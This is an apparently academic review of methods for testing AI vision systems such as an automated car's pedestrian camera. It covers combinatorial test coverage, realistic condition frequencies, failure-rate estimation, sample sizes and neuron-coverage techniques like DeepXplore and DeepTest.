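One experiment tested whether smaller sets find the same problems by simulating a car cutting in ahead of an automated one. All 640 combinations of five parameters took 225 minutes to run, while a pairwise set of 80 took 104 minutes. Both sets revealed the same two causes of collisions. But each cause was a single starting position of the automated car, which led to a collision whatever the other parameters were. Sixteen tests, one for each starting position, would have revealed both, so the experiment doesn't show that pairwise tests find failures that involve several factors.

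The rule for choosing *t* also does not distinguish factors that tend to occur together, such as weather and road condition, from factors that interact. Only the number of interacting factors should determine *t*. For example, a wet road at night reflects headlights, and drops on the lens may spread the reflections. A tester who set *t* to 2 because only the wet road and the drops tend to occur together could miss a failure that occurs only when all three factors are present.

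Unlike the DLR team, Madala and colleagues remove no combinations. Their twelve tests include rain on a dry road and snow on a dry road. They argue that apparently infeasible combinations are worth analysing because they might reveal unknown safety problems. This argument is fair for rain on a dry road, which can occur at the start of a shower, but weaker for snow in hot weather.

### Rules that are wrong or out of date

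Someone usually notices a missing rule when they try to produce an impossible picture and fail. A wrong rule is harder to notice because it removes a possible combination from both the test set and the total, so coverage can still reach 100%.

Both of the camera's rules could be wrong. The snow rule fails if "mild" begins too close to freezing. The other could fail because steam rising from hot asphalt after a summer shower may look much like thin fog to a camera. Keeping a doubtful combination is safer than removing it, since an unnecessary test takes some time but omitting a needed one may leave a failure undetected.

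Rules can also become wrong when the list of levels changes. "When it is hot, visibility is clear" and "when it is hot, there is no fog" mean the same as long as clear and fog are the only levels. If the tester adds smoke, the first rule excludes smoke in hot weather, when wildfires are most likely, and the second allows it. Wu and colleagues describe research on this problem and on tools that show testers which combinations a change has added or removed. Other tools can find rules that contradict each other and levels that no permitted test can contain. None of these tools can check whether a rule matches real weather, such as whether snow falls at 3 °C.

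A tester can check a rule that excludes a combination of conditions by searching recordings and weather records for cases that break it, such as pictures labelled both "hot" and "fog". Each case is either a labelling error or evidence that the rule is wrong. Finding none is weaker evidence that the rule is right, especially if the recording crew seldom drove in hot weather.

One proposal in the survey is to infer rules from web searches and exclude pairs of values that return very few hits. For weather, this could remove the rare combinations that the developers also overlooked.

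### Testing just outside the ODD

If the manufacturer excludes snow from the ODD, another 12 of the 72 conditions drop out, leaving 60. But unlike hot snow, which cannot occur, these are conditions a car can still encounter. Deleting them from the test list along with the impossible combinations would leave the system's response to snow untested.

The tester can keep the 12 snow conditions on a second list, where the system passes if it recognises that it has left its ODD and responds in time, such as by alerting the driver. Six tests are enough to cover every pair of values for visibility, light and lens in snow. The tester should report coverage separately for the second list, so that a lack of tests outside the ODD is visible even when coverage inside it is good.

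Each of these tests should break only one limit of the ODD. Suppose the ODD excludes both snow and visibility below 100 metres, and a test combines snow with a visibility of 50 metres. If the system gives a warning, the tester can't tell whether it recognised the snow or only the low visibility. A separate test with snow and good visibility would show whether the system recognises snow.

For continuous factors, the most informative tests are close to the limit. A system that gives a warning when visibility is 50 metres may drive on without one at 90 metres. The tester could therefore use visibilities of 110, 90 and 70 metres and record when the warning appears. At 110 metres, the system should still detect pedestrians and give no warning, because a system that always warned would pass every test outside its ODD.

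## Giving dependent conditions their real frequencies and estimating failure rates

After removing the impossible combinations, the pedestrian camera's testers still have to decide how many pictures to give each remaining combination. To estimate how often the camera will fail in operation, they need the joint distribution of the five factors, which gives the frequency of every combination of levels. Weather services publish marginal distributions, such as how often it snows and how often it is cold. The frequencies of combinations are much harder to find, and a program that draws each factor separately gets them wrong.

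### Snow in warm weather

Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 10% of the time, and a program picks the temperature and precipitation for each test independently. Out of 100 tests, about ten will have snow, and about seven of those will be in weather too warm for it.

Discarding the seven impossible tests or changing their temperature to cold would distort the frequencies. Discarding them leaves 93 tests, of which three have snow and 30 are cold. The share with snow drops from 10% to 3.2%, less than a third of what it should be, and the share with cold weather rises from 30% to 32.3%. Changing their temperature keeps snow at 10% but raises cold weather to 37%.

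Both frequencies can be right only if all the snow falls in the cold 30% of the time:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Mild or hot | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

It therefore has to snow in one third of the cold cases. A program can do this by drawing the temperature first and then, if it is cold, choosing snow with probability one third.

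### What the separate frequencies leave open

Here the two frequencies and the snow rule determine every entry in the table, but most pairs of factors have no such rule. Suppose it rains 20% of the time and the lens is wet 15% of the time. Rain and a wet lens coincide 15% of the time if the lens gets wet only in rain, never if all the wetness comes from dew and spray from wet roads, and 3% of the time if the two are independent.

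The overall failure rate depends on how often the conditions occur together. If a camera misses 30% of pedestrians when it rains and the lens is wet, and 5% otherwise, its overall miss rate is 8.75% when the two conditions coincide for 15% of pedestrians, 5% when they never coincide, and 5.75% when they coincide for 3%, as they would if they were independent. A tester who knows the frequency of each condition but wrongly assumes independence could therefore underestimate the miss rate by about a third.

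Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, quantifies this gap. For two factors with *n* and *m* levels, the marginal distributions leave (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) numbers of the joint distribution undetermined, which is four for temperature and precipitation. Specifying the joint distribution of all five camera factors takes 107 independent numbers, and the marginal distributions supply only eight.

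The best source for the missing numbers is a record of several factors at once. If a weather station logs temperature, precipitation and visibility every hour, a tester can count how often their levels coincide. Weather stations don't record whether a car's lens is wet. The manufacturer's own recordings may show it, but they also depend on when and where the crew chose to drive. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD itself from collected data. An ODD derived this way would reproduce any gaps in the recording schedule. Where no joint records exist, the tester has to assume something about how the factors depend on one another.

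### Season and hour as shared causes

Fog and a low sun often occur together, although neither causes the other, because both are common in the early morning. A Bayesian network represents this with arrows from the hour, the shared cause, to each factor that depends on it. Every factor has a table that gives the probability of each of its levels for every combination of its causes' values.

Suppose a fifth of all driving takes place in the morning. There is fog in 10% of morning driving and 1.25% of the rest, which makes 3% overall. The sun is low in 60% of morning driving and 10% of the rest, or 20% overall. If fog and sun have no further connection, they coincide in

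0.2 × 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.0125 × 0.10 = 1.3%

of driving. Multiplying the overall frequencies would give 3% × 20% = 0.6%, less than half as much.

For the pedestrian camera, a program could draw each test case from a network in this order:

1. Draw the season and the time of day.
2. Draw the temperature and the light, each from a table that depends on both.
3. Draw the precipitation from a table that depends on the temperature and allows snow only when it is cold.
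4. Draw the visibility from a table that depends on the temperature and the time of day.
5. Draw the state of the lens from a table that depends on the precipitation.

With four seasons and four times of day, these tables contain 91 independent numbers, whereas a full table of the seven factors would contain 1,727. They need fewer numbers because the tester leaves out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. For example, this network has no arrow from the time of day to the lens, so if morning dew wets the lens, the program will generate too few cases with a wet lens and a low sun, one of the combinations the testers worry about most.

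Wiesbrock accepts Bayesian networks in principle but thinks their probability tables can't be maintained for a large ODD. For instance, splitting "cold" into "cold" and "very cold" would change the tables for temperature, precipitation and visibility.

### Copulas

A copula describes how factors vary together, separately from how often each value occurs. It works with percentiles. If only 5% of hours are colder than −4 °C, that temperature is at the 5th percentile. Let *F*₁(*x*) be the percentile of temperature *x* and *F*₂(*y*) that of visibility *y*. The copula *C* then gives the probability that both values are at or below these levels:

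*P*(temperature ≤ *x* and visibility ≤ *y*) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*), *F*₂(*y*))

A tester can replace one country's temperatures with another's and keep *C*, assuming that temperature and visibility are related in the same way in both countries.

The choice of copula matters most for extreme conditions. If temperature and visibility were independent, both would be in their lowest 1% in one hour out of 10,000. With the common Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, this happens in about 13 hours out of 10,000. Another type of copula with the same correlation can roughly double that number. Ordinary weather data contain few such hours, so they give little evidence about which type is right.

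A vine copula builds the joint distribution of many factors from copulas for pairs. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses one to estimate how often airliners overrun the runway. The model has 12 factors taken from recorded flights, including headwind, landing mass and the time between touchdown and braking. A full vine for 12 factors needs 66 copulas, one for each pair.

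Stefani and colleagues report that in 2024 Höhndorf and others applied vine copulas to an ODD for AI verification, leaving out implausible or improbable combinations. Stefani and colleagues object that each pair of factors adds parameters that may be difficult to measure. Copulas are also awkward for factors such as the type of precipitation, whose levels have no natural order and therefore no percentiles.

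### A joint distribution from frequencies and rules

Wiesbrock tries to avoid both large tables and the need for complete joint records. He starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties. He adds probabilities to it and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). The modeller supplies three kinds of information:

- marginal frequencies, for instance from a meteorological institute
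- logical rules, such as no snow in warm or hot weather
- functional links, such as a curve of the typical temperature at each time of day

An algorithm then calculates a joint distribution with these marginals and turns it into a Bayesian network.

Since many joint distributions have the same marginals, the algorithm needs a criterion for choosing one. Wiesbrock uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. In his illustration, each bakery bakes a fixed number of loaves, each shop sells a fixed number, and a planner decides which bakery supplies which shop so that the loaves travel as short a distance as possible. To link season and temperature, the method treats seasons as the bakeries and temperatures as the shops. The "distance" is the difference between a temperature and the season's typical temperature.

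Suppose winter and summer each make up 25% of the year, and spring and autumn together make up 50%. The weather is cold 30% of the time, mild 50% and hot 20%. The modeller links winter to cold, spring and autumn to mild, and summer to hot. The algorithm can start at the cold end and assign all of winter to cold weather. The other five percentage points of cold weather come from spring and autumn, and their remaining 45 points are mild. Summer supplies the last five points of mild weather and all 20 points of hot weather.

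In this solution it is never mild in winter, which is too strict. Wiesbrock therefore adds noise:

*p*(*i*, *j*) = *uᵢ* exp(−*β*(*i* − *j*)²) *vⱼ*

Here *i* numbers the seasons and *j* the temperatures, both from 0 to 2. The exponential term makes a combination rarer the further apart *i* and *j* are. The factors *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* restore the marginal frequencies, and the algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows and columns of the table until their totals match those frequencies. A large *β* links season and temperature tightly, and *β* = 0 makes them independent. The table shows the percentage of the year for each combination.

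| Season | Temperature | Tightest link | *β* = 1 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | cold | 25 | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| Winter | mild | 0 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| Winter | hot | 0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Spring, autumn | cold | 5 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Spring, autumn | mild | 45 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Spring, autumn | hot | 0 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Summer | cold | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Summer | mild | 5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Summer | hot | 20 | 14.0 | 5.0 |

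To choose *β*, Wiesbrock matches the model's correlation to that in a sample of real data. The modeller still needs some joint records, but far fewer than for a complete table. Without them, *β* is a guess, and the tester should calculate the failure rate for several values of *β*.

The noise should not apply to hard rules. With *β* = 2 for the link between snow and cold in the earlier example, about 6% of the snow would fall in weather that is too warm. Contradictory frequencies can also produce snow in warm weather. If one source gives 10% for snow and another gives 8% for cold weather, no joint distribution with those frequencies can satisfy the snow rule. Optimal transport still returns the nearest solution, with snow in warm weather 2% of the time, so the tester should check the finished table against the rules.

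For simplicity, Wiesbrock also assumes that temperature and precipitation are independent, apart from the snow rule, and that season and time of day are independent. The second assumption holds for clock hours but not for levels such as "night", because nights are longer in winter.

He demonstrates the method on a railway, with models of the track, signals, stations, crossing roads and weather. Many of the frequencies are only illustrative. In the AI-LOK research project, a rudimentary version of the method supplied test cases that the team rendered in simulators to test an object detector. This shows that the method can generate scenes, but not that their frequencies match those on a real railway.

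### Weighting the results

Once the tester knows how often each condition occurs, the test set itself doesn't have to be representative. The overall failure rate *F* is the average of the rates in the separate conditions, weighted by frequency:

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *wₙfₙ*

Here *fᵢ* is the failure rate measured in condition *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of operation in that condition.

Suppose the pedestrian camera detects 98% of pedestrians in clear air and 80% in fog. On a test set split evenly between the two, it detects 89%. If 3% of the car's operation is in fog, the camera will detect 0.97 × 98% + 0.03 × 80% ≈ 97.5% of pedestrians on the road, so the test-set figure understates its performance there.

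Wiesbrock makes the same point with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose pictures are 90% cats measures a recognition rate of 94%, while one whose pictures are 90% dogs measures 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio in Germany at three dogs for every four cats, which gives a true rate of 90.7%. Both testers would have found this rate by weighting their results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

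The weights have to use the same unit as the failure rate. The camera's miss rate is a share of pedestrians, so the weight for fog should be the share of pedestrians the car meets in fog, not the share of hours with fog. If fog is present for 3% of the hours but half as many people as usual are out walking then, the weight is about 1.5%. Annual weather averages need a similar correction because people drive less at night.

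Weighting can't correct a failure rate measured on too coarse a level, such as "fog" when the fog is mostly thin in the test pictures but dense on the road. Wiesbrock recommends dividing levels until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, though he concedes that this can hardly be done systematically.

### Why fog needs its own requirement

This camera would meet a requirement of 97% detection overall, although it misses one pedestrian in five in fog. Fog accounts for 3% of encounters but 24% of the misses. If an update raised detection in clear air from 98% to 98.5%, detection in fog could fall from 80% to 64% without changing the overall rate.

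The total also depends on where people drive. For a fleet in a valley that is foggy 15% of the time, the same camera would detect 95.3% of pedestrians. A manufacturer that has promised only an average of 97% could keep its promise nationally while exposing people in that valley to much more risk.

Wiesbrock uses an invented example of a system that detects people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. He concludes that each group needs its own limit and its own test. In a PEON, the tester fixes the skin colour and draws all the other factors from their distribution for that group. Similarly,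 if the tester fixed visibility at "fog", the program would draw more mornings and more cold weather than in the set as a whole.

Separate requirements change how the tester should divide the pictures. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, each with one pedestrian. The table gives the 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Pictures | Overall detection rate | Detection rate in fog |
|---|---|---|
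| 970 clear, 30 fog | ±1.0 | ±14 |
| 500 clear, 500 fog | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |

The even split makes the overall estimate slightly less precise but the fog estimate four times as precise. The evenly split set is better for most purposes, as long as the tester weights the results.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

If a system fails in a share *p* of all cases, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% at *p* = 0.001:

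0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The system therefore has to pass 2,995 tests without a failure. The required number of tests is roughly three divided by the target failure rate. Wiesbrock mentions a target of 99.9999% for detecting people on railway tracks, which would take about three million tests.

This zero-failure rule holds only if the tester fixes the number of tests beforehand, draws them in real proportions and counts each one. If one test fails, the tester can't just keep testing until 2,995 tests pass. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests from the start. If the developers change the model after a failure, the new model needs a new set of tests.

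The tests must also be independent, and consecutive frames are not. If each pedestrian appears in 30 consecutive frames, 2,995 frames support a miss rate below 3% rather than below 0.1%.

The rule also rejects many good systems. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, twice as good as required, the system has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. One of Wiesbrock's formulas limits this risk too. For a required rate *p*₀ and an expected true rate *p*, the number of tests is

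*n* ≥ [*a*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *b*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. Both are 1.645 when each risk is 5%. With *p*₀ = 0.001 and *p* = 0.0005, the result is about 31,500 tests, more than ten times as many as under the zero-failure rule, but the system can fail some of them and still be accepted.

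A failure-rate requirement for fog needs its own count of fog tests. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in fog takes 2,995 fog tests without a failure. A representative test set with 3% fog would need about 100,000 tests in total to include that many.

### Importance sampling for rare conditions

Importance sampling draws rare conditions more often than they really occur and corrects for this afterwards. If a condition *x* has real frequency *p*(*x*) and the tester draws it with frequency *q*(*x*), each failure in that condition counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of tests.

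Suppose the camera misses half of all pedestrians when fog, a wet lens and a low sun coincide, and almost none otherwise. The three coincide in 0.1% of encounters, so the true miss rate is 0.05%. A representative set of 10,000 tests would contain about ten such cases and produce about five misses. The number of misses would vary by chance, usually between one and ten, so the estimated miss rate would usually lie between 0.01% and 0.10%.

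With importance sampling, the tester could give the combination 20% of the tests, or 2,000 cases. About 1,000 of them would be misses, each with a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The estimate would be about 1,000 × 0.005 / 10,000 = 0.05%, and it would usually lie between 0.048% and 0.052%.

This precision depends on the real frequency of 0.1% being correct. If the combination occurs ten times as often, the estimate is ten times too low, however many cases the tester runs. The method also performs badly when the tester oversamples the wrong conditions. Suppose another condition makes up 1% of encounters but only 0.01% of 10,000 tests. A single miss there has a weight of 100 and raises the estimated failure rate by one percentage point.

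The tester may not know beforehand which conditions cause the rare failures. Höhndorf and colleagues use subset simulation, which approaches a rare failure in stages. They cite the European Commission's target of less than one accident per ten million flights by 2050, a rate too low for an airline to measure by counting accidents. For runway overruns, the method has these steps:

1. Draw a set of random virtual flights and calculate each one's stop margin, the length of runway left when the aircraft comes to a halt.
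2. Keep the flights with the smallest margins, typically a tenth of the set.
3. Generate new flights from these and again keep the tenth with the smallest margins.
4. Repeat until enough flights overrun the runway, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

Estimating an overrun probability of one in ten million takes seven stages, each with a conditional probability of one tenth. At 1,000 flights per stage, this requires about 7,000 flights, whereas plain random sampling would need ten million on average to produce one overrun. The new flights resemble the ones they were generated from, so they provide less information than the same number of independent flights. The vine copula keeps the combinations of wind, mass and braking realistic throughout.

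Someone testing the pedestrian camera in a simulator could use a similar margin, such as the distance left for braking when the camera first detects the pedestrian. The method requires knowing which successes were close to failure, and a result of only "detected" or "missed" would not show this.

### Completeness or representativeness

Wiesbrock argues that results from combinatorial test sets, such as the pairwise sets for the pedestrian camera, are not valid "without additional statistical information" about where the system will operate. These sets include each level about equally often, whatever its real frequency. The strict form of Stefani and colleagues' completeness criterion requires a test set to include every remaining combination, however unlikely. A joint distribution therefore can't shorten the list of required combinations, but it can help the tester decide which missing ones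 to add first.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two sides have different aims. Wiesbrock wants to estimate how often the system will fail in operation, which requires real frequencies. Stefani and colleagues want to check whether any condition remains untested, and a representative set can easily leave out rare ones. If a condition occurs in one encounter out of 20,000, a random set of 10,000 tests has a 61% chance of not containing it.

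Wiesbrock's objection is therefore right about failure rates but too broad as a criticism of combinatorial testing. If a pairwise test reveals that a system misses a pedestrian on a foggy night, that weakness is real however rare foggy nights are. He reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in experiments that he, Grube and others published in 2024. Those experiments used a simple example, and he leaves a detailed comparison with conventional methods for later.

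His own method of reusing old combinatorial results, which weights them by real frequencies, also requires test data for every combination that occurs with more than negligible probability. The pairwise tests for the pedestrian camera include only 11 of the 72 possible conditions, and weighting can't supply results for the other 61.

Stefani and colleagues, for their part, acknowledge that treating all combinations equally can direct effort towards improbable ones.

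One test set can provide both the completeness and the representativeness that EASA asks for. Suppose the tester can run 10,000 tests on the pedestrian camera. Running 29 in each of the 72 conditions, which is usually enough to reveal a miss rate of one in ten, uses 2,088 of them. The tester can draw the other 7,912 from the conditions in their real proportions, then weight all the results by condition to estimate the overall miss rate.

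For larger ODDs, even one test per combination may be too many. Before a certification authority lets the tester leave out very unlikely combinations, it should consider their total probability as well as their individual probabilities. A thousand combinations that each occur once in 100,000 encounters together make up 1% of encounters, and a system that failed in all of them would fail ten times as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows.

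## Coverage measured inside the network, and searches for failures

Every coverage measure described so far needs a list of conditions and can't reveal a condition missing from that list. Some researchers therefore measure how many of the model's internal parts a test set activates. Others search for inputs that cause failures, without measuring coverage.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation.

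Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. They learn almost nothing from it about a neural network, because the network runs the same lines for every picture and only the numbers change. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave 15 networks ten random inputs each, which ran 100% of the code in every network.

They instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test set. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs covered at most a third of the neurons in any network, and only 2.5 to 3.9% in the three driving networks.

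Suppose one layer of the pedestrian camera's network has just four neurons, and four pictures produce these activations:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Night | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Clear day | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the clear-day picture activates all four neurons, so coverage is 100% without any bad-weather pictures. At a threshold of 0.8, the four pictures together cover three neurons, or 75%. The fog picture adds no coverage at either threshold, even if it is the only one in which the camera misses the pedestrian. This could plausibly happen in a real network, since fog lowers contrast and many neurons respond to contrast.

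### Ranges, combinations and surprise

Later measures record more than whether a neuron was active. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, a set of finer measures by Ma and others. One divides each neuron's range of activations during training into *k* sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If each of the four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training and *k* is 5, there are 20 sections. The four pictures reach four sections each for neurons 1 and 3 and three each for neurons 2 and 4, for a total of 14 out of 20, or 70%. The fog picture now adds to coverage because low activations have their own sections.

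Another DeepGauge measure, neuron boundary coverage, is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its range and one below, so the four neurons have eight. A picture that pushes neuron 1 to 1.2 would cover one of them, or 12.5%.

*DeepCT*, by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, applies *t*-way coverage to neurons, treating each neuron as a factor with two levels, active and inactive, and counting the combinations within a layer. Four neurons form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 in total. With the threshold at 0.5, the four pictures cover 20 of them (83%), and without the fog picture they would cover only 16 (67%). A stricter version counts only the pairs for which all four combinations occur, here four of the six. A layer with 1,000 neurons already has about two million pairwise combinations.

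To test the idea, Ma and colleagues used two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They first made 10,000 random changes to each of 1,000 digits, which caused mistakes on 266 of the digits. They then sampled 50 of the digits on which no random change had caused a mistake, and used a solver to look for the smallest change to each that would produce a missing combination of neurons. About 10% of the resulting tests caused a mistake, including at least one for each of the 50 digits.

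This comparison favours DeepCT because Ma and colleagues had removed the digits on which random testing worked. DeepCT's solver also searches for precise changes to individual pixels, which random testing does not. Running the same solver with targets unrelated to coverage would show whether the neuron combinations helped. The changes were adversarial, so the experiment provides no evidence about weather.

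Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how unlike the training data an input's activations are. One version works with distances between sets of activations:

surprise = *a* / *b*

The surprise of a new picture is *a* divided by *b*, where *a* is the distance from the new picture to the nearest training picture of the class the model predicted, and *b* is the distance from that training picture to the nearest training picture of any other class. A foggy picture with *a* = 6 and *b* = 3 has a surprise of 2, and a clear one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 has a surprise of 0.25. To calculate coverage, the tester divides the surprise scale into sections and counts those that contain at least one picture.

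For the pedestrian camera, the individual scores may be more useful than the coverage. If nearly all foggy pictures score higher than clear ones, the training data probably contain too little fog. But a high score doesn't identify the cause, and a picture of pure static could score higher than any fog.

### The loop in DeepXplore and DeepTest

A coverage measure can also guide the production of new tests. DeepXplore needs several networks that do the same task, and it uses their disagreement as the test oracle:

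1. Take a picture to which all the networks give the same label.
2. Choose one network to mislead, and in each network choose a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Calculate how changing each pixel would affect the networks' outputs and the chosen neurons.
4. Change the picture slightly in the most useful direction.
5. If the networks now disagree, keep the picture and record which neurons it activates. Otherwise go back to step 3.
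6. Continue with other pictures until coverage reaches the target.

In step 4, the program tries to increase

Σ *Fₖ*(*x*) − *λ*₁*Fⱼ*(*x*) + *λ*₂*n*(*x*).

*Fⱼ* is the chosen network's confidence in the original label, and the sum is the other networks' total confidence in it. The last term, *n*, is the activation of a chosen neuron. A large *λ*₂ makes the program concentrate on new neurons, and with *λ*₂ = 0 it ignores coverage.

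Pei and colleagues allowed this search to make only certain changes, because without limits it would produce ordinary adversarial pictures. To imitate lighting, the program must brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, and to imitate dirt on the lens, it may only darken small patches. In one street picture, a driving network correctly steered left, but when the program darkened the picture slightly, the network steered right into a guardrail. The simulated dirt is less natural than the lighting, because the program puts each patch where it disrupts the network's output most.

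*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network. The program picks two alterations at random, such as rotation and blur, and applies both to a picture. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier picture activated, the program keeps it, tries the same alterations again before picking others, and later alters the new picture further. After a set number of unsuccessful attempts, it moves on to another picture.

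To find failures, the program uses a metamorphic relation, under which the steering angle should hardly change. A picture fails if

(*θ* − *θₜ*)² > *λ* × *MSE*.

Here *θ* is the human driver's angle, *θₜ* is the model's angle for the altered picture and *MSE* is the model's average squared error on unaltered pictures. This rule allows larger errors from worse models. One of the three models, Epoch, had an *MSE* of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees. With *λ* = 5, its angle could differ from the human driver's by almost 18 degrees before it counted as a failure.

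The guided search is good at raising coverage. In Epoch, 100 original pictures activated 25% of the neurons, 7,000 altered versions activated 41%, and 221 pictures from the guided search activated 51%. The largest of the three networks inside another model, Rambo, had 97% coverage with the 100 original pictures alone, which left little room for improvement. The same pictures can therefore produce very different coverage in different networks, so a target such as 90% doesn't mean the same thing for every network.

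### Does activating more neurons reveal more failures?

With *λ* = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures in three models. Most did not come from the coverage-guided search:

| Source of the pictures | Failures |
|---|---|
| Fog filter | 4,448 |
| Rain filter | 741 |
| Single alterations, such as blur | 330 |
| Coverage-guided search | 820 |

Tian and colleagues made the fog and rain images with Photoshop filters and did not select them for coverage. The Rambo model failed 4,112 times on images with the fog filter, which is almost two thirds of all the failures. The guided search produced 13% of the failures.

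Tian and colleagues justify measuring neuron coverage by reporting that it is correlated with the steering angle. The rank correlation was strong for Epoch (0.78), but only −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two models. These correlations relate coverage to the angle itself, not to whether the angle is correct.

In three experiments with 2,000 digits each, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without the coverage term. Including the term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point each time but reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14%, in one case from 871 to 776.

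They reply that counting failures is misleading, since a program can make hundreds of nearly identical pictures that fail for the same reason. With the coverage term, the pictures differed from the originals by 7 to 30% more, measured by the sum of pixel differences. The point about counting is right, but this measure of variety is weak. In these experiments the program could only make a whole picture brighter or darker, so a larger difference mostly means a stronger change in brightness, not a new kind of failure.

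Tests can also reach complete coverage while falling far short of a thorough test of a car's vision. Starting from 12 street scenes and altering their lighting, DeepXplore covered 100% of the driving networks, excluding the fully connected layers, which are hard to activate, in about ten to twelve seconds.

The best-known criticism came from Harel-Canada and others in 2020. They added a term that rewards neuron coverage to existing adversarial attacks, to raise coverage deliberately. Higher coverage produced test sets that found fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs and spread the model's answers less evenly over the classes. In the same year, Yan and others found that a coverage-driven method revealed defects less effectively than attacks that follow the model's error directly. Yang and others confirmed this in a 2022 replication with a larger model and sharper pictures.

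These studies are strong evidence against the claim that more coverage means more defects found. However, they compare coverage with adversarial attacks, which are very good at causing mistakes but don't imitate weather. Coverage might still help choose among realistic images of fog and rain, though that can't be assumed.

There is evidence that activation patterns carry some information about what an image shows. In one digit classifier, Pei and colleagues found that two pictures of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while pictures of different digits shared about 46. Neuron coverage can therefore partly reflect the variety of objects in a test set. But this comparison doesn't show whether coverage reflects different conditions within a class, and a model has to recognise a pedestrian in fog as well as in sunlight.

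Researchers continued to use the measure despite the doubts. *RobOT* (2021) reports that most methods for testing deep-learning models relied on neuron coverage or a variant of it. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states that high coverage cannot show that a test method is effective. In their 2025 survey of 89 studies, Guo and colleagues write that the field assumes a link between greater coverage and finding more errors. They list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

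Neuron coverage also does not correspond to meaningful changes such as blur or brightness, and does not account for their combined effects, as Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestifAI*. The pedestrian camera's testers cannot tell from a neuron coverage of 90% whether any picture shows fog through a wet lens.

### Combinations in a latent space

A compromise is to use a generative model to find the factors. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, which are its coordinates in the latent space. In a variational autoencoder, training also pushes each coordinate towards a standard normal distribution, so most values lie close to zero. A tester can then draw new coordinates, and the second half of the network turns them into a picture.

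Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) use this in a program called CIT4DNN, which builds a covering array from the latent coordinates:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on pictures like those the tested model will receive.
2. Divide each coordinate into intervals that are equally likely. With four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
3. Generate a covering array, with the coordinates as factors and the intervals as levels.
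4. Choose a point within the intervals of each row and turn it into a picture.

For handwritten zeros, one coordinate might control the slant and another the stroke thickness. If each is divided into ten intervals, ten pictures can cover every interval once, and 100 can cover every pairing of a slant interval with a thickness interval.

Rare pictures lie far from the centre of the latent space. With two coordinates, for example, 97% of points lie within 2.65 of the centre and 99% within 3.03. A tester who wants rare pictures can accept only points between those distances. This works like a constraint on combinations of weather. If each coordinate is in one of the two middle intervals, the point is at most 0.95 from the centre, so the program removes those combinations. The remaining rows still cover every *t*-way combination possible in the outer ring.

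Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with Sinvad, which also searches for failures with a generative model. CIT4DNN achieved nine times as much latent coverage, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs, it achieved 107 times as much coverage and found 111 times as many faults. The coverage result is expected, because CIT4DNN builds its tests to reach 100% on that measure. The fault counts are more interesting, but they depend on each picture having the right label. In the study of invalid inputs, many of Sinvad's house-number pictures did not have the right label.

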